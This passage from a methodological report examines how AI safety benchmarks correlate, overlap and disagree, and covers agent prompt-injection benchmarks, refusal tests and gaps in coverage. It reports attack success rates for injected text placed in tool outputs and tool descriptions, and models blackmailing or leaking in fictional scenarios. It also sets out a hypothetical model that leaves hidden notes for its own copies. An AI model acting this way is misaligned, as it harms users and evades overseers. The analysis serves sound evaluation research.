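observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.6, would correlate at only 0.6. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether low correlations came from noise or from evaluations measuring different things, because developers rarely publish repeated runs.

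A high correlation can also mislead, since two tests may correlate only because more capable models score higher on both. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks unrelated to robots, and removed its influence. The average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to six. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench still correlated at 0.78, so they seem to share something more specific than general ability. A similar check would be useful for safety suites, because two tests that correlate only through general ability might well give different results for a capable model with a particular flaw.

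### Counting independent signals

A suite of 12 tests has 66 correlations, which is too many to take in at once. Effective dimensionality reduces them to one number that estimates how many independent signals the suite behaves as if it had. The calculation starts from the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Its eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the models' variation lies along each of a set of unrelated directions. Effective dimensionality is

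ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

In the invented suite, suppose that E1 and E2 correlate at 0.9 and that E3 correlates with neither. The direction that E1 and E2 share has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the difference between them has 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and E3 has 1. So

ED = (1.9 + 1 + 0.1)² / (1.9² + 1² + 0.1²) = 9 / 4.62 ≈ 1.95

The three tests count as slightly less than two. This figure isn't a literal count, because the formula gives a lower number whenever one direction dominates. If E1 and E2 were exact duplicates, the eigenvalues would be 2, 1 and 0, and the result would be 1.8, even though the suite would contain two different tests. The result would fall below 2 because the duplicated signal takes up more of the total.

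There is also a shortcut that needs no eigenvalues. For k tests whose squared correlations average q,

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1) × q)

The average squared correlation can't be smaller than the square of the average correlation, so the robotics suite, with 12 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.487, has an effective dimensionality of at most about 3.3. Once general ability is removed, the limit rises to about 7.1.

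*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied a version of the measure to 22 benchmarks and suites. It subtracted each test's average but didn't rescale the scores to a common spread, so tests with more widely spread scores count for more. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, reports six scores per model, which behaved like 1.7 signals across 4,576 models. Two of the six tests, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), correlated at 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the figure of 1.7 by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other test.

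Measured overlap can depend on whether a researcher analyses categories or single items. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models use software functions correctly, and it has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao grouped the categories by their correlations and got seven clusters. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, were nearly interchangeable. When they analysed 1,000 individual items instead, they got an effective dimensionality of 1.5, which describes the items and not the 20 categories.

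MMLU-Pro shows the opposite pattern. Its 14 subject scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, compared with 6.8 for its individual questions. Averaging many questions into a subject score cancels each question's peculiarities and leaves mostly general knowledge. Researchers who report an effective dimensionality therefore need to state what each column of their score table represents.

Large values also need to be compared with chance. Sha and Zhao calculate that if N models answered T items at random, the effective dimensionality would be about TN / (T + N). That gives 98 for the function-calling items, so a result of 1.5 is far from random. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, had one of the highest values at 29, but only about eight of its dimensions could be distinguished from random data, and only two or three reappeared when the researchers split the models into halves. Sha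 and Zhao recommend the measure for finding redundancy and treat its value as an upper limit. They add that a low value is not a flaw in a test meant to measure one thing.

### From single answers to hidden traits

Effective dimensionality measures how many signals there are but doesn't identify them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the most detailed attempt to identify them for safety benchmarks. It combines two methods that psychologists developed for exams and intelligence tests.

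Item response theory models the answers to individual items. In the version that the study uses, the chance that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 passes it 73% of the time, and a model with an ability of 0 passes it 27% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 56% and 44%, so the item would reveal little about either model. "Ability" here means only a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards, which may be refusing a request or answering it.

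The researchers collected one answer per item from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, and scored each answer with the method its benchmark prescribes. After they removed items that had no valid answers or that gave every model the same result, 5,067 of 5,255 items remained. Exams usually have thousands of test-takers and a modest number of questions, while here the proportions are reversed, which makes the estimates unstable. When the researchers fitted the model to half of the population, the 25 most discriminating items of one benchmark kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. (The same estimates can help evaluators choose items for a much shorter test.)

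Fitting each benchmark separately gave every model eight abilities, one per benchmark. The next step, factor analysis, used the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. It treats each ability as a weighted sum of a few latent factors (unobserved traits), plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. The weights are called loadings. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.95 and 0.94 would produce a correlation of 0.89. The program estimates the loadings by fitting all the correlations at once.

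One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three and named them after the benchmarks they connect:

- Refusal strictness connects HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard runs the other way, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with those two.
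- Truthfulness connects TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm connects AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, which covers health questions. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.58, and the factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Effective dimensionality squares every correlation, so it treats negative correlations the same as positive ones. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the formula gives 1.35, which makes the three look highly redundant. Yet a model that refuses everything would do very well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and terribly on OR-Bench-Hard.

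The number of factors is uncertain. One standard check supported three factors, and a variant of it supported two. When the researchers analysed all the items together, without assuming that each benchmark measures a single ability, adding a third dimension improved predictions less than half as much as adding the second. They conclude that at least two dimensions are robust. This is enough to reject a single "safety" score for these eight benchmarks, but the third factor is less certain.

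### A rival explanation for the three groups

The benchmarks also differ in how they turn an answer into a score, and these differences match the three groups exactly.

| Group | Benchmark | Intended subject | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Language model trained for the task |
| | AHB | Harmful requests | Language model |
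| | OR-Bench-Hard | Needless refusals | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | BLEURT, a program that rates similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harmful requests | String matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Health questions | String matching |

Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they are not all in the same group, so subject does not determine the groups. The three with language-model judges are together, but Do-Not-Answer is grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench is grouped with Health-ORSC.

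The scoring method could produce such a pattern. String matching usually looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that refuses in its own words could get misleading scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The two benchmarks would then correlate because the same models would be scored wrongly on both. If groups of four, two and two formed at random, only one of the 210 possible arrangements would match the table. That figure overstates the evidence, though, because a classifier and BLEURT are different tools, and counting them as one kind is tempting only after seeing the result.

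The study's appendices don't settle the matter. One examines how noisy the scorers are. When the researchers collected answers again from the same model, a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 25% on TruthfulQA. Such noise would weaken TruthfulQA's correlations, but it wouldn't by itself strengthen its correlation with Do-Not-Answer. The analysis of all items together uses the same scores as the main analysis, so any effect of the scorers would appear in both. No appendix scores one benchmark's answers with another benchmark's scorer.

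Shared scoring probably doesn't explain all the overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain similar requests, and a cautious model would do well on both and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Shared scoring is most plausible as an explanation for the two smaller groups, which combine benchmarks on different subjects.

### Separating the subject from the scorer

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for this kind of problem. Researchers measure every trait with every method, then compare the correlations between the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ, and more strongly than scores for different traits that share a method.

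The invented suite contains a small version of this design, because E1 and E2 both test hate speech and self-harm advice. Suppose again that E1 uses written questions and E2 long conversations, and that the developer reports the two subjects separately. The correlations could come out in either of these ways:

| Pair of scores | If the subject matters more | If the method matters more |
|---|---|---|
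| Hate speech in E1 and hate speech in E2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hate speech in E1 and self-harm advice in E1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the right-hand case, the coverage matrix would show four ticks in two columns, but the suite would mostly measure how models handle written questions and how they handle conversations.

Researchers could reuse the answers they already have for the eight safety benchmarks. The most informative step would be to score the answers to AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer with HarmBench's language-model judge. If both benchmarks then joined the refusal group, the scoring method would explain much of the original grouping. If they stayed where they were, the requests would be the better explanation.

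In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did something similar with five other benchmarks. They gave 13 open models the prompts from every benchmark and scored each answer with every benchmark's scorer, which produced 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. A model's rate of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but they call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

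The ForbiddenQuestions scorer was almost useless for comparing models because it counts nearly any kind of answer as unsafe. It flagged 97% of the answers to ForbiddenQuestions prompts, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, flagged about 12% of the same answers.

These differences in level don't directly explain groups of correlated tests. A strict scorer could lower every model's score by 20 points and leave all the correlations unchanged. The study also compares how benchmarks rank models on one kind of harm at a time, which is a better guide. Here each "method" was a whole benchmark, with its own prompts and scorer. For fraud, the average correlation between different benchmarks was 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. Only four of ten categories passed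 the test, all by small margins, while privacy, political campaigning, and hate and harassment failed badly. Two benchmarks marked as covering privacy may therefore be based on rather different ideas of what a privacy failure is.

A larger study gives mixed support to the idea that scoring creates the groups. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They tested whether a shared subject or a shared answer format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. When they divided formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for subject.

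This result is not decisive, because format and subject are almost impossible to separate in the collection. Only tests of refusal and needless refusal use a language-model judge, and all but one of the refusal tests do. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, which fits the scoring explanation but is only one case.

Desai and colleagues' comparison of bias tests is cleaner. If a test measures gender bias, its results should resemble those of other gender-bias tests. But scores for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than scores for gender from different benchmarks. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark that appears in several of the suites above, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage provided, and a model may choose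 the stereotyped answer either because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

### Is even one benchmark a single signal?

Any analysis that uses one score per benchmark assumes that each score measures one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with data from Stanford's HELM Safety suite. Four of the suite's datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, models passed 92–94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, 81 models passed an average of 67% of 398 items.

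The researchers hid 20% of the results and tested how well different models of the data could predict them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and can be converted into the typical probability given to the correct result. The best version with a single ability reached about 72%. This rose to 77% in a version with separate abilities for three kinds of item: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A version with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories, did only slightly better than the version with three.

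The copyright items were the most distinct. Their scores correlated at 0.45 with scores on direct requests and 0.60 with scores on requests in a scenario, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. This makes sense because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios still improved predictions, but only from about 75% to 76%.

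Using a single score can also make broader differences between developers look like differences on individual items. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability and found 13 items on which the two companies' models still differed. When they used separate scores for the three kinds of item, only one remained. They warn that the narrower scores may also have hidden some real differences between the companies.

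The same two language models judged every answer, so different types of scorer can't explain the split. The judges might still handle copyright cases differently, and the researchers didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer. The finding only slightly weakens the three-factor study, because the remaining split is small and that study probably left out the copyright items. It used 296 HarmBench items, 196 of them direct requests.

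Other benchmarks may be more uniform. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found strong evidence for a single dimension in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. It is worth checking whether each benchmark contains one signal or several.

### The answer depends on which models are in the table

Correlations describe a set of tests and a set of models together. If the models change, even the direction of a correlation can change. Take two invented tests and six models:

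| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Small 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Small 3 | 50 | 40 |
| Large 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Large 2 | 85 | 85 |
| Large 3 | 90 | 80 |

The correlation is −1 within both the small models and the large models. Among all six it is 0.92, because the large models beat the small ones on both tests. A researcher who used the whole table would call the tests near-duplicates, but a customer choosing between the three large models would find that the models that score higher on one test score lower on the other.

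Sha and Zhao found a real reversal of this kind. Scores on mathematics problems (MATH) and on reasoning about stories (MuSR) correlated at −0.64 among 188 selected models, but at about 0.5 in the full population of 4,576. They attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But the negative correlation among the 188 barely changed when they controlled for size, so how those models were selected probably matters too.

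Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are tested. For the leaderboard's six scores, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across different groups of models. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, it was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Tests that look redundant for ordinary models may be less redundant for the few models that matter most to a safety decision.

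The result can also depend on one developer's models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that the main patterns changed when the researchers left out Meta's models. When they used ranks instead of scores, a standard test retained no factors. In the study of eight safety benchmarks, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models often share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The 192 models also include no Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, so the study's three factors may not describe how the leading models of late 2026 differ.

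The method is least useful for a test that every model passes. The scores are all the same, so the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If 49 models score 100% and one scores 90%, the correlation is defined but depends entirely on how that one model did on the other test. Researchers usually remove such tests beforehand. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best models scored hardly better than the median model.

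In the invented suite, E4 consists of blunt questions about bioweapons. If every model so far has refused them all, an analysis of overlap would drop E4 and find that the other three tests behave like 1.95 signals. The result wouldn't show that the suite's only test for bioweapons had been left out. Evaluators should list such tests separately rather than treat them as redundant, because past scores can't show how they would relate to the other tests once a model begins to fail them.

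## When tests disagree or repeat each other, is that good or bad?

A low correlation between two safety tests can mean that they measure different things, so each adds information, or that at least one of them measures badly. When the correlation is high, the second test may be a waste of money or a useful check on the first. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to know how reliable each test is and what it is supposed to measure.

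### How unreliable tests hide agreement

Random errors in scores pull correlations towards zero, an effect called attenuation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, so if both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. A researcher who saw only this figure might conclude that the tests measure largely different things, although without the noise they would rank models in much the same way. Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root corrects for this. If both reliabilities were 0.9 instead, an observed 0.4 would rise only to 0.44.

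A test's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models, so it also depends on which models take the test. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and random error has a standard deviation of 4, reliability is 144/(144 + 16) = 0.9. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.5.

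Real rankings fit this prediction. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 open models under different combinations of prompts and scorers, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while one finance model in the middle moved across nine positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 wordings of the instructions given to a language-model judge. Switching between two wordings changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models on average, and the changes mostly involved models in the middle. Such tests can identify a plainly unsafe model, but a developer who uses them to choose between two similar models may be relying on noise.

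A test can also be repeatable but measure badly. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.69 in R-Judge, where π is 0.527. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, even though all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Correcting for noise doesn't help here, because F1 itself gives a high score for labeling every record unsafe.

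### Four agent benchmarks and twelve models

The best-known evidence that agent safety benchmarks disagree comes from Li and colleagues' May 2026 survey of agent benchmarks, which also compared 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints when under pressure to meet a target. On all four, a higher score is meant to indicate a less safe model.

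| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
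| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

To summarise the agreement, they used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and each model's ranks are added up. If the benchmarks agree, some totals are very low and others very high, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. For m benchmarks and n models,

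W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average, and T corrects for ties by adding t³ − t for every group of t tied models. A value of 1 means identical rankings. Li and colleagues reported W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, and concluded that the rankings were essentially unrelated.

That result is oddly low, because random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. A p of 0.94 means about 94% of random rankings would agree at least as well as these did. This could easily be chance, but it could also happen if one benchmark ran in the opposite direction to the others.

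InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to the calculation of W because ten of the 11 models with complete results scored 0.00, and Grok 4.20's 0.02 was one successful attack out of 50. InjecAgent did reveal a serious weakness in Llama 4 Maverick, but that model is excluded from W because it could not complete AgentHarm. The AgentHarm ranks are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 ties for safest and Qwen 3.5 35B ranks ninth, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (1–13% and 8–29%).

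### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

If the AgentDojo results are taken at face value, nearly every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.20 was the safest model. But the first three models resisted all 50 prompt injections in InjecAgent, and Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

Li and colleagues say the pattern arises because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers some precedent for this. It found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed to finish what the attacker wanted.

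However, the definition of the score gives a reason for doubt. The column is supposed to show the attack success rate, calculated as one minus "security", which is correct only if a high security score means the agent resisted. In the original benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues use a "security function" that checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so a positive result means the attack worked. Invariant Labs, a company with which three of them were affiliated, also describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. Subtracting such a score from one would give the share of attacks that failed, and 1.00 would be the best possible result.

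The comparison appears to have used a later version of the benchmark, whose documentation is ambiguous. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* defines security as "Whether the agent avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal" but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite.

Independent results mostly favour a reversal:

- Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran GPT-5.4 through 403 AgentDojo cases with the attack hidden in a tool's output. None succeeded. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 42%, compared with 55% in the table as printed and 45% if the column is reversed.
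- *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a different benchmark in which language models adapt their attacks over several turns, found that attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests and GPT-5.4 in 9.5%.
- Inspect Evals measured an attack success rate of 8.5% for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rise to 100% for Opus 4.6 would be an extraordinary decline.

Llama 4 Maverick's results support the opposite conclusion. As printed, they are poor on both injection benchmarks. After a reversal, attacks would succeed against the model only 8% of the time on AgentDojo but 42% of the time on InjecAgent. Both results could be right if the model often fails to finish AgentDojo's longer attacks, but this is a guess.

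Li and colleagues checked whether AgentDojo's results were consistent across its task areas and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between four of them. That check can't detect this kind of error, because reversing the scores in every area leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

The column is probably reversed, but no published source establishes it. Someone could settle the question by rerunning GPT-5.4 on a few cases and reading what the agent did. Meanwhile, W can be calculated from the printed scores both ways:

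| | Average for random rankings | As printed | AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks, 11 models | 0.25 | 0.19 (p ≈ 0.67) | 0.56 (p ≈ 0.014) |
| Without Grok 4.20 and InjecAgent | 0.33 | 0.22 (p ≈ 0.75) | 0.48 (p ≈ 0.17) |

The second row leaves out InjecAgent because all ten remaining models tie on it. Even as printed, the scores give 0.19, not the published 0.10, though the conclusion would be the same. With the column reversed, the benchmarks agree moderately, but much of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe model on all four. Without Grok 4.20, the agreement could plausibly be due to chance.

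A reversal would also change the sign of the study's strongest correlation, which is between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The printed value of −0.53 suggests a trade-off between resisting injections and respecting constraints, whereas +0.53 would mean that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. Either way, with only 11 models and nearly constant scores on one benchmark, the study has too little data to show that the four tests measure independent kinds of safety.

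### Disagreement that survives a rerun

*Safety, or Just Capability?* provides better evidence of real disagreement. It ran R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm on up to 22 models and found a correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

To check whether noise was responsible, the researchers repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they adjusted the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). For AgentHarm, this raised 0.93 to 0.96, and the other two benchmarks were at least as reliable. At these levels, noise from the choice of items would barely weaken the correlations between benchmarks. But each model ran only once per benchmark, so the check doesn't show how much scores would change in a second run.

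R-Judge and AgentHarm should disagree to some extent, since recognising danger in a record is a different skill from refusing a harmful task. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may come partly from incompetence.

Tests that measure much the same thing seem to agree. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. This is the pattern one would hope for, although the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

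Small groups of models can produce convincing patterns that later disappear. With only seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two skills. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Repeating a test is the most direct way to find out whether a disagreement is real. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the overall difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was small enough to be chance, but the models had different weaknesses. In a scenario about protecting a password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests and GPT-5.4 in one. In a scenario with forged authority, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 of 15 and the other two models lost none. These differences persisted when the researchers ran 60 contests per model in each scenario.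 Opus lost 30 password contests and GPT-5.4 lost 6, while Gemini lost 26 forged-authority contests and Opus again lost none. Keeping only one of these scenarios because both concern agent security would give a misleading picture of at least one model.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tested 26 small models on five safety suites, proposes a stricter standard. Under it, if two benchmarks cover the same or similar aspects of safety but rank models inconsistently, their results are of no use for decisions. This is reasonable for someone who wants a single ranking, but it depends on what counts as "similar". Applying the standard to the password and forged-authority scenarios could mean discarding a real and repeatable difference.

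### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety tests agree because they all partly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many common safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

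Newer results in *Safety, or Just Capability?* show that whether R-Judge looks like a test of ability depends on the scoring formula and the models tested. The researchers scored the same answers in two ways. When they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of general knowledge. When they counted only how many harmless records a model recognised, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested.

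More knowledgeable models don't always behave better either. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, but the uncertainty is large enough that this change could be due to chance.

Whether a correlation with general ability is a fault depends on the claim that the test is used to support. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen ought to correlate with general ability, because it measures a dangerous capability. If a test of safeguards correlates just as closely, its results are weak evidence of whether safety training worked, and a developer should compare models of similar ability before claiming an improvement. *Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark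 is good. A test scored by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero.

### Why test the same risk twice?

If two tests each detect a problem with probability 0.8 and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Together they detect it 96% of the time. If they miss exactly the same problems, the figure stays at 80% however many times the developer runs them. For cases in between,

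combined detection = 1 − [(1 − D)² + φ × D × (1 − D)]

where D is the detection probability of each test and φ is the correlation between their misses. With D = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, the pair detects 88% of problems. A shared cause such as a model's ability to recognise tests pushes φ up.

The correlation between two tests' scores is a different quantity from φ, so it isn't a reliable estimate of φ. It describes how the tests rank a whole group of models, most of which may not have the flaw in question, whereas φ describes what happens when a model does have it. Two tests could rank ordinary models almost identically and still differ on a model with the flaw.

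Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models with the same malicious text placed either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Changing the location reversed the order of 44.9% of the pairs of models, compared with about 50% expected for unrelated rankings. Adding the second location raised a model's worst attack success rate by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's rose from 0% to about 29% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 9% to 75%.

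A developer that had tested only tool outputs would have been right to trust the result for most models but badly wrong about those two. A defence's effect can also depend on where the attack is placed. On a subset of the tests, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18% to 10%, while the rate for attacks through descriptions rose slightly, from 51% to 55%. A second test can also be useful when it attacks the same location in a different way. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of relying on a fixed one, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. The fixed attack never succeeded, but the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time.

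Repetition can also expose errors in the tests themselves. The strange AgentDojo scores stand out largely because InjecAgent also tests for prompt injection and because other researchers ran AgentDojo separately. Without these comparisons, a reversed score would have been much harder to notice.

Using a second test takes more time and money, and it also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time and the errors are unrelated, at least one of the two will do so 9.75% of the time. Evaluators can treat a single failure as a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't dismiss it just because the model passed the other test.

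### When a second test is worth more than a first

Suppose an existing test detects a problem with probability D₁, and a new test would catch a share d of the problems that it misses. Adding the new test raises the chance of detection by

gain = (1 − D₁) × d

For a risk that nobody tests, D₁ is zero, so the gain is the new test's detection probability. If a risk already has a test that detects 80% of problems, an unrelated second test that is just as good adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A first test for an equally likely and harmful untested risk would add more if it detected more than 16% of cases. So when existing tests are good, a first test for an untested risk usually adds more than a second test for a covered one.

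In the invented suite, some of the existing tests are poor. Suppose that the developer can afford one of three additions, all at the same cost, and that misses are unrelated:

| New test | Detection before | Detection after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third test of hate speech, with a detection probability of 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| A patient attacker seeking bioweapon help, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
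| A first, rough test of undermining oversight, 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only the test of undermining oversight would raise coverage, from 5/6 to 6/6. But if the two problems are equally likely and harmful, the second bioweapon test is the better choice, because E4 finds so few problems that the cell is almost untested. The oversight test becomes the better choice if the developer can build one that detects more than 54% of problems, or if the new bioweapon test shares E4's weaknesses. For example, if the new bioweapon test caught only 30% of the problems that E4 misses, its gain would fall to 0.27, and the rough oversight test would be slightly better.

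## What can be said about risks that are on nobody's list?

A developer can weigh a new bioweapon test against a first oversight test only because both risks are on its list. Suppose that when the model in the invented suite gets stuck, it leaves notes on a public website for other copies of itself to read, and nobody has thought of this problem. The suite's coverage is still 5/6, because coverage is a share of the listed cells. If someone discovers the behaviour and adds it to the list, coverage falls to 5/7, or about 71%, although neither the model nor the tests have changed. A developer that looks hard for new risks can therefore have a lower coverage figure than one that doesn't look.

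### Few benchmarks look for surprises

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests and whether they understand it, meaning they have evidence of how things go wrong. Risk managers call this grid the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

| Kind of risk | Aware of it? | Understand it? | Benchmarks | Typical approach |
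|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | Test a familiar risk with set triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | Search for new forms of a familiar risk |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | Take up a documented problem that safety testers have neglected |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | Look for behaviour that nobody predicted |

One of the two benchmarks in the last row used a language model to write the test questions, and the other, LLMArena, had several models interact. Their results included some surprises, such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones and models in a group following each other.

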